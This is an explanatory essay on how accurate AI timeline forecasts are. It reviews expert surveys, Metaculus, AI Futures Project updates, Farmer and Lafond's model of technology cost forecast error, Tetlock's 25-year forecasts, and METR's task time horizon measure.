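Zhang and colleagues resurveyed the 2016 respondents in late 2019 and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. As a group, these 49 moved their 50% date for HLMI from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the shift is not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that three years of progress had led them to expect HLMI sooner. A separate group of 289 researchers, contacted for the first time, gave 2060 for a slightly easier definition (better than the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks).

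The same researchers were more optimistic about particular tasks, giving earlier dates than the 2016 group for 13 of 18 milestones, even though Zhang and colleagues now asked when someone would publicly achieve each milestone, not just when it would be feasible. The date for AI writing a best-selling novel moved from 2059 to 2034. Respondents who expected milestones early were not significantly more likely to expect HLMI early, so one should be cautious about treating a good record on milestones as evidence for someone's HLMI date.

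AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against comparing most of the 2019 answers with the main series because the wording changed. The four main rounds are easier to compare:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | about 740 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
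| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Grace (2022), *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, first gave the 2022 survey's date as 2059, which was later corrected slightly. She noted that the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six years of that reduction were just time that had passed. The date for automating all occupations moved 26 years later, so anyone who read only that question in 2022 would have concluded that researchers had lost confidence.

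The large revision came a year later, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, when respondents' forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecasts for the 32 milestones moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later, so the revision did not come from a general rethink of specific tasks. Grace and colleagues had also invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but found that this made no notable difference to opinion.

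Respondents gave the latest answers in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish them until September 2026. The HLMI date moved another five years earlier, to 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and the results could plausibly be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks it probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

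Forecasters with a track record have been no steadier. On the website Metaculus, people make scored forecasts on thousands of questions, and the combined prediction gives more weight to those who have done well. One popular question asks when an AI will pass a Turing test, do well on a school-leaving exam and play video games, among other things. By Alexander's account, the predicted date started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, and then climbed most of the way back for no obvious reason. It fell sharply again around April 2022, when Google published PaLM. In May, DeepMind followed with Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm. ChatGPT and GPT-4 barely changed the date. Some of the forecasters who changed their minds admitted that PaLM mostly confirmed a scaling trend that people could already read about.

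Forecasts based on explicit models also changed. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when someone would be willing to pay for it. Her median date for transformative AI was 2052. In 2022 she revised it to 2040, partly because GPT models had impressed her, but also because she had lowered her bar for transformative AI and corrected some inputs, such as the cost of compute.

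### What large revisions imply

Forecasts should change when news arrives, but a forecaster who already expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now. Repeated revisions in the same direction, like those to the HLMI dates since 2016, therefore suggest that respondents were slow to use what they knew, though three revisions are too few to prove it.

The size of the revisions provides a separate check. For the average date in a well-calibrated forecast, the following holds:

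variance today = expected variance after the news + variance of the revision

New information should not typically move a forecast by more than its standard deviation, a measure of how uncertain the forecast already was. If a forecaster's distribution has a standard deviation of ten years, a 13-year revision can happen once by bad luck, but if revisions that large happen regularly, the original distribution was too narrow. For moves of about 20 years to be normal, as on Metaculus between 2020 and 2022, the standard deviation would have to be at least 20 years.

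By this standard, the combined HLMI forecast holds up better than its critics might expect. In 2022 it gave a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, so a 13-year shift in the median was well within its range. Part of that range came from averaging people who disagreed, not from each person being unsure. The milestone forecasts fail much more clearly. Eight of nine outcomes fell outside the group's 90% intervals, which would almost never happen if the intervals were sound, unless the errors were closely related.

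ChatGPT met five milestones at once, so a forecaster who missed one was likely to miss them all. Wider intervals on each milestone would have helped, but forecasters also needed to allow for a single method solving many of the problems together.

### Shorter tests

Forecasts over a year or two have also gone wrong in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters overshot on the whole, though its writer doesn't think they should change their views much as a result. Those who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later.

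Some individuals were much further off. *2025 in AI predictions* grades a collection of public statements. Aidan McLau had given a 60% chance that during 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics, but none did. Victor Taelin had offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of the year an AI would prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could, and that prediction was also graded false. These examples show that people inside the field can be far too optimistic, though bold public claims are hardly a fair sample of forecasters.

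Metaculus users have done reasonably well on yes-or-no questions. Vasco Grilo, a forecaster on the site, compared their predictions on 1,373 questions with a simple formula that estimates an event's probability from how often it has happened before. The users beat the formula by 1.25 points over all questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. The AI questions may just have been harder. Many questions on the site close within a year, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for the next decade will be.

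Experts can also underestimate a trend that is already under way. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. Experts' median answer was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records on other questions, said 3.5 hours, and the public said 3. The same month, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's task time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If that rate also holds at 80% success, AI would reach about 5.5 to 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

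These three belong to the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario follows AI month by month to the end of 2027, when AI systems are doing most AI research and progress has become extremely fast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for this "intelligence explosion" had moved to 2028 by publication, but the team kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year.

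AI 2027 contains more checkable numbers than most long scenarios. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that the quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's three years would take about four and a half. But AI companies' revenue was ahead of the prediction and pulling further ahead, according to a comment published at Second Thoughts by someone involved in the grading.

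AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. An important reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. In April 2026, Kokotajlo then moved his median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates became slightly earlier again in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

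In November the revision was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was advancing AI about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even their most aggressive model in August had put the chance of this below 4%. They had earlier pushed back their forecast for coding automation, partly because they expected less speed-up from AI, so the apparent size of the speed-up surprised them. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

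That estimate is much less solid than the earlier grading. METR would not be surprised if the true overall rate were 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and the estimate covers only research speed, while the 65% figure came from a collection of measures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks many people who revised their dates after METR's report were correcting an earlier failure, since the companies had already been describing how fast their work was going.

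*AI 2027* was too fast on most of its numbers for 2025 but may prove too slow on one of the most important for 2026. The surveys also erred in both directions. Researchers surveyed in 2022 greatly underestimated progress on language tasks, while those surveyed in 2016 were too optimistic about laundry and Angry Birds. No simple correction, such as moving every expert's date ten years earlier, would have fixed both errors.

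There are also few ten-year forecasts to learn from. The 15 milestones that the 2016 respondents placed exactly ten years ahead are not due until 2026, though Alexander had already marked six of them as met by early 2023. Most of those six involve language or code, and much of the progress came from improvements in the same few language models, so they are closer to one observation than to six. Hanson's respondents described the past twenty years and left the extrapolation to him, so they made no dated forecasts to score. Evidence on how wrong ten-year forecasts usually are will therefore have to come mostly from other fields.

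## How fast does forecast error grow with the horizon?

Cost records are useful for measuring forecast error because they cover many technologies over decades. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, polystyrene and milk. They then measured the error of forecasts that assumed each cost would keep changing at its recent average rate.

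Those rates differ enormously. A watt of solar capacity became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has stayed within a factor of about three for 150 years, with no long-term trend. The cost of nuclear electricity has roughly doubled or tripled. Sceptics can ask why such trends should continue, and Farmer and Lafond wanted to answer with a probability measured from data.

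### Two sources of error

They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year *t*, *μ* is the drift and *n*ₜ is the shock. The shocks average zero, and the volatility, *K*, is their typical size. One order of magnitude is about 2.3 natural-log units, so a volatility of 0.3 is 0.13 orders of magnitude. A shock of that size multiplies or divides the cost by about 1.35.

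Most earlier work fitted a straight line to the logarithms and treated each year's distance from the line as temporary. If solar prices stall for three years, someone using that method expects them to fall quickly to where they would otherwise have been. Someone using a random walk forecasts from the current price and doesn't expect the lost progress to be made up.

To forecast *τ* years ahead, one takes the current value and adds the estimated drift, *μ̂*, once for each year. The error is then

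error = *τ*(*μ* − *μ̂*) + the sum of the next *τ* shocks

Independent shocks partly cancel, so their variances add and the sum has a variance of *K*²*τ*. A mistake about the drift never cancels, because the forecaster repeats it every year. If the estimate averages *m* yearly changes, its variance is *K*²/*m*, and multiplying the mistake by *τ* multiplies its variance by *τ*². Adding the two parts gives

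expected squared error = *K*² (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The shocks and the uncertainty about the true rate contribute equally to the error when *τ* = *m*, that is, when the forecast horizon is as long as the period covered by the data. At shorter horizons, most of the error comes from the shocks, and the typical error on the logarithmic scale grows roughly with the square root of the horizon. At longer horizons, most of it comes from uncertainty about the true rate, and the error grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

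Suppose a forecaster has ten years of data on a trend with a volatility of 0.3:

| Forecast horizon | Shocks (*τ*) | Misjudged drift (*τ*²/10) | One standard deviation, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 10 years | 10 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 20 years | 20 | 40 | 10 |

About two outcomes in three should lie within a factor of 3.8 of the forecast at ten years and within a factor of 10 at twenty. For the 80% interval, the factors are about 5.6 and 20. Knowing the true drift exactly would reduce the two-in-three factor at twenty years from 10 to 3.8, with the remaining error coming from the shocks.

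The estimated drift depends only on the first and last values in the record, because averaging the yearly changes cancels every value in between. Apart from reducing measurement error, measuring more often therefore does little to improve the estimate, so testing hundreds of language models over three years still provides only three years of data on drift.

A structural break has the same effect as throwing away the older data. With two years of data since a break, *τ* + *τ*²/*m* for a ten-year forecast is 10 + 100/2 = 60, the same as for a twenty-year forecast based on ten years of data. If the reasoning models of late 2024 permanently changed the rate of progress, a ten-year forecast made in 2026 has only about two years of relevant data.

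Forecasters usually also have to estimate the volatility from the same few years, and a calm stretch can make a trend look steadier than it is. Farmer and Lafond allow for this with Student's *t* distribution, which gives large misses a higher probability than the normal distribution does. With *m* yearly changes, the expected squared error measured against the estimated volatility rises by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). It increases by 29% with ten changes and doubles with five.

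### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

For the test they dropped 13 technologies, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, that showed no statistically significant improvement. For each of the other 53, they took every possible starting date, estimated drift and volatility from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast each later year up to twenty years ahead. This produced 6,391 hindcasts.

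The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks were correlated, so a year of unusually fast improvement tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond extended the model to let a fraction *θ* of each year's shock carry over into the next. With *θ* = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones within statistical uncertainty at all twenty forecast horizons. In the example above, this leaves the one-year factor at 1.4 but raises the others to 2.9 at five years, 5.9 at ten and 23 at twenty.

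Some of that agreement is built in, because they chose the value 0.63 to match the errors. Averaging the values estimated for individual technologies gives only about 0.25, which their tests reject. The fit is still some evidence for the model, because a single value might not have fitted all twenty forecast horizons. They also found little sign that extreme shocks were more common than the model assumes, or that errors grew faster with time than they would under a random walk.

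As *m* rose from 4 to 16, the longer records reduced forecast errors by about as much as the formula implies. This is good evidence for extrapolation, because using older data would have made the forecasts worse if trends broke often. Farmer and Lafond found several clear structural breaks in their records but concluded that breaks are too small and too rare to prevent useful forecasting. They did not model the breaks separately, but the hindcasts included the periods when breaks occurred, so the measured errors include their effect.

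The evidence is thinner at long range. Going by the listed record lengths, only nine of the 53 technologies have the 26 years of data that a twenty-year hindcast requires. One of the nine is American milk, which has 79 years of data and, by the same count, supplies about a fifth of all the hindcasts. Giving each technology equal weight did not qualitatively change the results. Forecasts up to eleven years ahead showed no significant bias in either direction. Beyond that, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast, though with so few technologies this could reflect the histories of a handful of products.

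*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a 2021 study that compared experts and statistical models on six energy technologies. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. Adjusting every long extrapolation towards slower progress, as the milk and metals data might suggest, would have made these forecasts less accurate.

Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable:

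| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Milk (United States) | 2% | 0.02 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36% | 0.38 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 0.32 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 |

Across all 53 technologies, volatility is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in log units. This straight-line fit accounts for 87% of the variation. Farmer and Lafond had no reason to expect this relationship. They suggest that risk and return may trade off in technological investment as they do elsewhere, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations. The volatility of 0.3 in the worked example is about right for computer hardware but much too high for chemicals, most of which have volatilities of 0.1 or less.

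These forecasts use time as the only predictor of cost. Under Moore's law, in the general form that Farmer and Lafond test, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which dates from 1936, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In 2013 Nagy and colleagues compared these and other rules on nearly the same data. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law not far behind, while Farmer and Lafond describe the two as roughly tied. Farmer and Lafond also caution that Nagy and colleagues fitted trend lines, and so treated shocks as temporary, and that their short-range forecasts were less accurate on average.

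Wright's law also requires a forecast of production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tests the law with the same hindcasting method, but it assumes that cumulative production is known in advance, which it isn't in a real forecast. Similarly, anyone who predicts AI capability from training compute must first predict the compute.

### Are unit costs a fair comparison for AI?

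The price of computation is also a unit cost, and it has fallen 1.5-fold a year for sixty years. At that rate, it would fall about 3,300-fold over twenty years. Given that long a record, a volatility of 0.3 and correlated shocks, the 80% interval runs from roughly 220-fold to 50,000-fold. The interval is wide, but even its low end is a large fall in price, so a government could use it to decide whether to plan for much cheaper computing.

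Algorithmic efficiency also resembles a unit cost, with compute in place of money. But if it grows threefold a year, it improves faster than any of the 53 technologies, including DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves relating a technology's volatility to its rate of improvement, and extending them to threefold a year gives volatilities of about 0.54 and 0.86. With ten years of data, one standard deviation in a ten-year forecast would be a factor of 11 or 46, even without correlated shocks. On the wider estimate, an outcome one standard deviation below the forecast 59,000-fold gain would still be a gain of about 1,300-fold.

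Training compute behaved differently. A forecaster extending its old trend in 2012 would have estimated a volatility of about 0.34 from the straight-line fit. With sixty years of data and correlated shocks, one standard deviation of forecast error at ten years would have been a factor of about 4.7. The 16,000-fold miss was about six standard deviations, which is practically impossible under the model.

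The cause was spending, which can change faster than a unit cost. Engineers can cut a unit cost only as fast as they find improvements, but a company can multiply its training budget by ten within a year or two if it expects to earn the money back. Past budgets are little help in predicting when that will happen. For the same reason, a budget can stop growing much more abruptly than a chip price can stop falling.

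The random walk also has no ceiling, whereas many quantities follow an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) fit such curves to forecast how widely people will use a technology, and test the method's accuracy. Their 90% interval for solar power in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a 16-fold range, with a median of about 85, which is similar to all the useful energy people consume today. Even the most aggressive official scenarios they examined project less solar power than this forecast, so a forecast can contradict the prevailing view despite a wide interval.

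Capability is harder to place in this reference class. Televisions changed in quality between 1960 and 2020, while a kilowatt-hour stayed the same, and Farmer and Lafond regard such changes as a weakness in their own data. AI systems change much more than televisions do, and no agreed unit of capability exists. METR's task time horizon comes closest to one, because it measures tasks in hours of human work. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that both the time horizon and compute have grown exponentially since 2019. In their model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so the trend in capability depends on the same budgets that broke the trend in 2012. The smooth curve since 2019 is therefore not good evidence of low volatility.

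The formula also assumes a fixed drift. If AI sped up AI research, the drift would change and errors could grow faster than *τ*². Farmer and Lafond mention that such processes are easy to construct, although their cost data did not strongly support one. They also cite long-run studies of computing that found accelerating improvement, and suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only over fifty years or less.

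None of these studies includes a comparable test on machine learning, and the field's short history would allow few long hindcasts. INET Oxford, the research institute where Farmer and Lafond developed their method, has announced a programme to study how quickly AI tools spread and improve. For now, a forecaster can apply the error formula with some confidence to chip prices, more tentatively to efficiency, and hardly at all to companies' spending decisions.

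### What past long-range judgements can teach

Statistical methods need a series of numbers to extrapolate. Many questions about the next twenty years don't have one, so forecasters rely on judgement, whose accuracy is much harder to measure. Farmer and Lafond report that expert forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades, but they still recommend using expert opinion alongside their method.

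In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for systematic evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found a few large studies and commissioned another, but could learn little from any of them. Many of the forecasts were hard to judge because they were vaguely worded or gave no probabilities. Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. For example, one forecaster predicted in 1967 that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The commissioned study found two sources for the true number, but they differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Statistical agencies can also stop collecting the relevant data before a forecast's target date.

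A high rate of correct forecasts may only mean that the questions were easy, such as whether the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. Measuring skill requires comparing the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as an extrapolated trend or a poll of educated people from the same date, and past studies rarely included one. The forecasters also had little reason to be careful because, as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check the results.

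When one group forecast better than another, researchers could seldom tell why, because they had not randomly assigned people to different methods. It is also unclear how far results from one kind of forecast apply to another. Many of Muehlhauser's colleagues, for instance, have been trained in calibration, which earlier forecasters probably were not.

These reasons limit the case against long-range forecasting as much as the case for it. Open Philanthropy points out that most of the "long-term" forecasts in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on the judgement of political experts covered only three to five years. People often cite the book to claim that expert predictions fall to the level of chance after about five years. Accuracy did decline towards chance over the period covered, but by less than Muehlhauser had assumed when he first heard the claim. Tetlock's later and better-known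 forecasting tournament provides even less evidence about forecasts decades ahead, since most of its questions closed within six months.

### A test over 25 years

Tetlock had also collected some much longer forecasts, and the last of the 25-year ones came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published the results in 2023 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They chose outcomes that change slowly, so that forecasters had a fair chance. Between 5 and 25% of the cases had to change over 25 years.

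In 1988, 13 people gave the probability that each of a list of countries would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. Another 34 people answered in 1997, and they also judged whether borders would change or regions would secede. The researchers counted four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group as experts on borders. The rest were well-educated generalists. Most people spent about an hour on the nuclear questions, or roughly a minute per country.

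Tetlock and colleagues graded the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. They compared people with two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that gives every country the true frequency of change as its probability, which nobody could have known beforehand.

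| Question and forecast horizon | No change | True frequency | Generalists | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

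On nuclear weapons, the experts' average score at 25 years matched or beat either rule's average at every horizon beyond five years, and it remained clearly better than the generalists'. Experts had given an average probability of 72% to countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that did not, while generalists had given 52% and 13%. When experts gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists, so they did not do well simply by raising the alarm more often.

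Experts were no better than generalists at forecasting border changes. Both groups beat the simple rules, but the Brier score rose 2.5 times as fast with the forecast horizon as it did for nuclear weapons. At 25 years, experts gave the changes that occurred an average probability of only 37%, slightly less than the generalists' 41%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb relies on well-understood engineering principles, while political science has no equally firm account of why borders change.

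Forecasters were also poor at extending a risk over a longer time. If an event has a constant chance *f* of happening in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

A 1% yearly risk therefore compounds to 63.4% over a century, and a 20% risk over five years compounds to 67% over 25 years. Most people whose five-year answer was 10% or more gave lower answers for later dates than this formula implies, as if they had started from the short-range number and adjusted too little. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula. The risk need not stay constant, so a gap between someone's answers and the formula is not always a mistake.

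Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy at every horizon and helped most at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues think that much of the disagreement at 25 years was random noise, which averaging removes. At five and ten years a more elaborate method did slightly better, perhaps because forecasters still had different useful information to combine.

The experts' lead is less secure than the number of forecasts suggests. Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, changed their nuclear status, and the same events count more than once across the two surveys and the forecast horizons. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10%, so they rounded many small risks down, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that easy questions in a calm period favoured the forecasters.

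They checked how much the result depended on how history went. When they counted Iran as having obtained a nuclear weapon between 2008 and 2022, the experts' advantage grew slightly. In 1997 the experts put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. The experts scored better because no war occurred, but they would have scored worse if one had occurred before 2007. We can't tell from one history which group judged the risk correctly.

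For machine learning, the most important limitation is that the questions were about things that change slowly. Predicting "no change" was already hard to beat over five years on nuclear weapons, but it would have failed badly for AI in the early 2020s. The nuclear result shows that specialists can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead when the main requirements are physical and well understood. Chip factories and power stations may be similarly predictable. The border result is a better warning for questions that depend on what governments, companies or researchers will choose to do.

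## How much does the answer depend on the measure and the years chosen?

To extrapolate AI capability, a forecaster must choose a measure and a range of past years. METR's task time horizon shows how much the choice of years matters. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizon with a larger set of tasks and fitted separate growth rates to models released since 2019, 2023 and 2024 (METR, 2026). The table extends each rate from Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model with a horizon of 320 minutes, then the longest on METR's list. The table counts a work-year as 2,000 hours.

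| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 10 years | Task time horizon after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6× | about 390,000× | about 1,000 work-years |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9× | about 250 million× | about 670,000 work-years |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17× | about 2.5 trillion× | about 6.7 billion work-years |

The highest forecast is about five times the lowest after one year and more than six million times the lowest after ten. The task in the highest ten-year forecast would occupy everyone employed in the world for roughly two years.

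Neither the slow rate nor the fast rate has much data behind it. The slow rate depends heavily on three old models (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) that METR could not re-test, so it reused earlier estimates. The fast rate covers only about two years. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* reproduces a later fit, which gives a doubling time of 188 days for the full record and 129 days since 2023. Shortening the full-record doubling time by just over eight days raises the ten-year growth by about 80%.

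The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Since 2023, it was 165 days on METR's previous set of 170 tasks and 131 days on the new set, for mostly the same models. Over ten years, those rates give 4.4-million-fold and 250-million-fold growth. To make the new set, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new set is better but measures a slightly different quantity.

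### How METR measures a task time horizon

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with other METR researchers, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts the same tasks several times. METR assumes that a model's chance of success, *p*, falls with the length of the task, *t*, along this curve:

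*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

METR chooses *h* and *β* to fit the model's results as closely as possible. When the task length *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success, so *h* is its task time horizon. *β* determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of length *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which can be far shorter than *h*.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the result describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR times are new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

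The data are thinnest at the task lengths the best models have now reached. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. For the rest it relied on estimates, and it thinks roughly one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four. No task was longer than 30 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

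In March, METR (2026) corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' task time horizons, which lowered some of them by 20%. In the same analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 had a task time horizon of 12 hours, though it occasionally failed at very short tasks. When the analyst changed all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. It fell even though the changed results were strictly better, because the fitted curve could drop more steeply without the failures on short tasks.

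Such errors change the growth rate only if they affect some models more than others, and some mainly affect the newest models. METR suspects that its longest tasks are shorter than it estimated, and one method of correcting for this lowers the best models' task time horizons by about 30% and leaves models from before Opus 4.5 nearly unchanged. If a forecaster measures growth over two years and the true final value is 30% below the measured one, extending the trend over ten years compounds the error five times and makes the ten-year growth about six times too large (1/0.7⁵). METR could not rule out a reduction of 60%, which would make it about a hundred times too large.

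### What would a thousand-year task be?

METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and people cannot trivially split it. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as one-hour tasks. Debugging a complex system is a better example of a long task, because each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

METR could in principle pay someone to do a task that takes a few weeks and time them. But a career is about 80,000 hours, so nobody could finish a longer task alone, and there is no fact about how long one person would need. People complete projects that take thousands of work-years, such as designing an airliner, by dividing the work, and the total time then depends on how well they organise themselves.

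From Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the trend reaches 80,000 hours in about 7.5 years at the slowest rate in the table and about 3.4 years at the fastest, so all the ten-year extrapolations exceed that length. They imply that AI would by then be able to do any well-specified software task that a single person could, whether the extrapolated figure is 1,000 or 6.7 billion work-years. If a system succeeded more than half the time at tasks of every length, it would have no finite task time horizon, because the fitted curve would never reach 50%.

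### Longer tests and ordinary work

METR has since extended its tests. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results on a new set with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. That rate would give 11-billion-fold growth over ten years. The doubling time is a second-hand figure, but it suggests that growth continued past the point where the old tasks ran out.

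Models did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

Company data on everyday research work make the choice of measure matter even more. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates how often its coding agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help. From March to October 2026 the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. One can put these four percentages into METR's formula, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths:

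| Success rate | Task length, March | Task length, October | Doubling time | Growth in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | about 5 months | about 16 million× |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months | about 85× |

The agents became much better at long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones, so someone who needs 80% reliability would make a very different forecast from someone who accepts 50%. The calculation is rough, especially the 80% row, which extrapolates the fitted curve to tasks far shorter than any in the data. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved.

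In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar result from the same company's data. After allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he finds that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes, and that the figure for Google is about nine minutes. Extrapolations of METR's chart give task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam says the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

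Part of the gap was predictable because a company's own experts work faster than METR's freelancers, perhaps up to ten times faster. Messy tasks probably account for much of the rest. The trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar in METR's own tests, so the flat 80% row may reflect the kind of work rather than a general failure to become reliable. Either way, a forecast based on METR's chart is little help in predicting when a company could leave an agent unsupervised.

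### Can an index of many tests do better?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids depending on one set of tasks by pooling many benchmarks. It builds on the method of Epoch AI's 2025 paper on combining benchmarks, which gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

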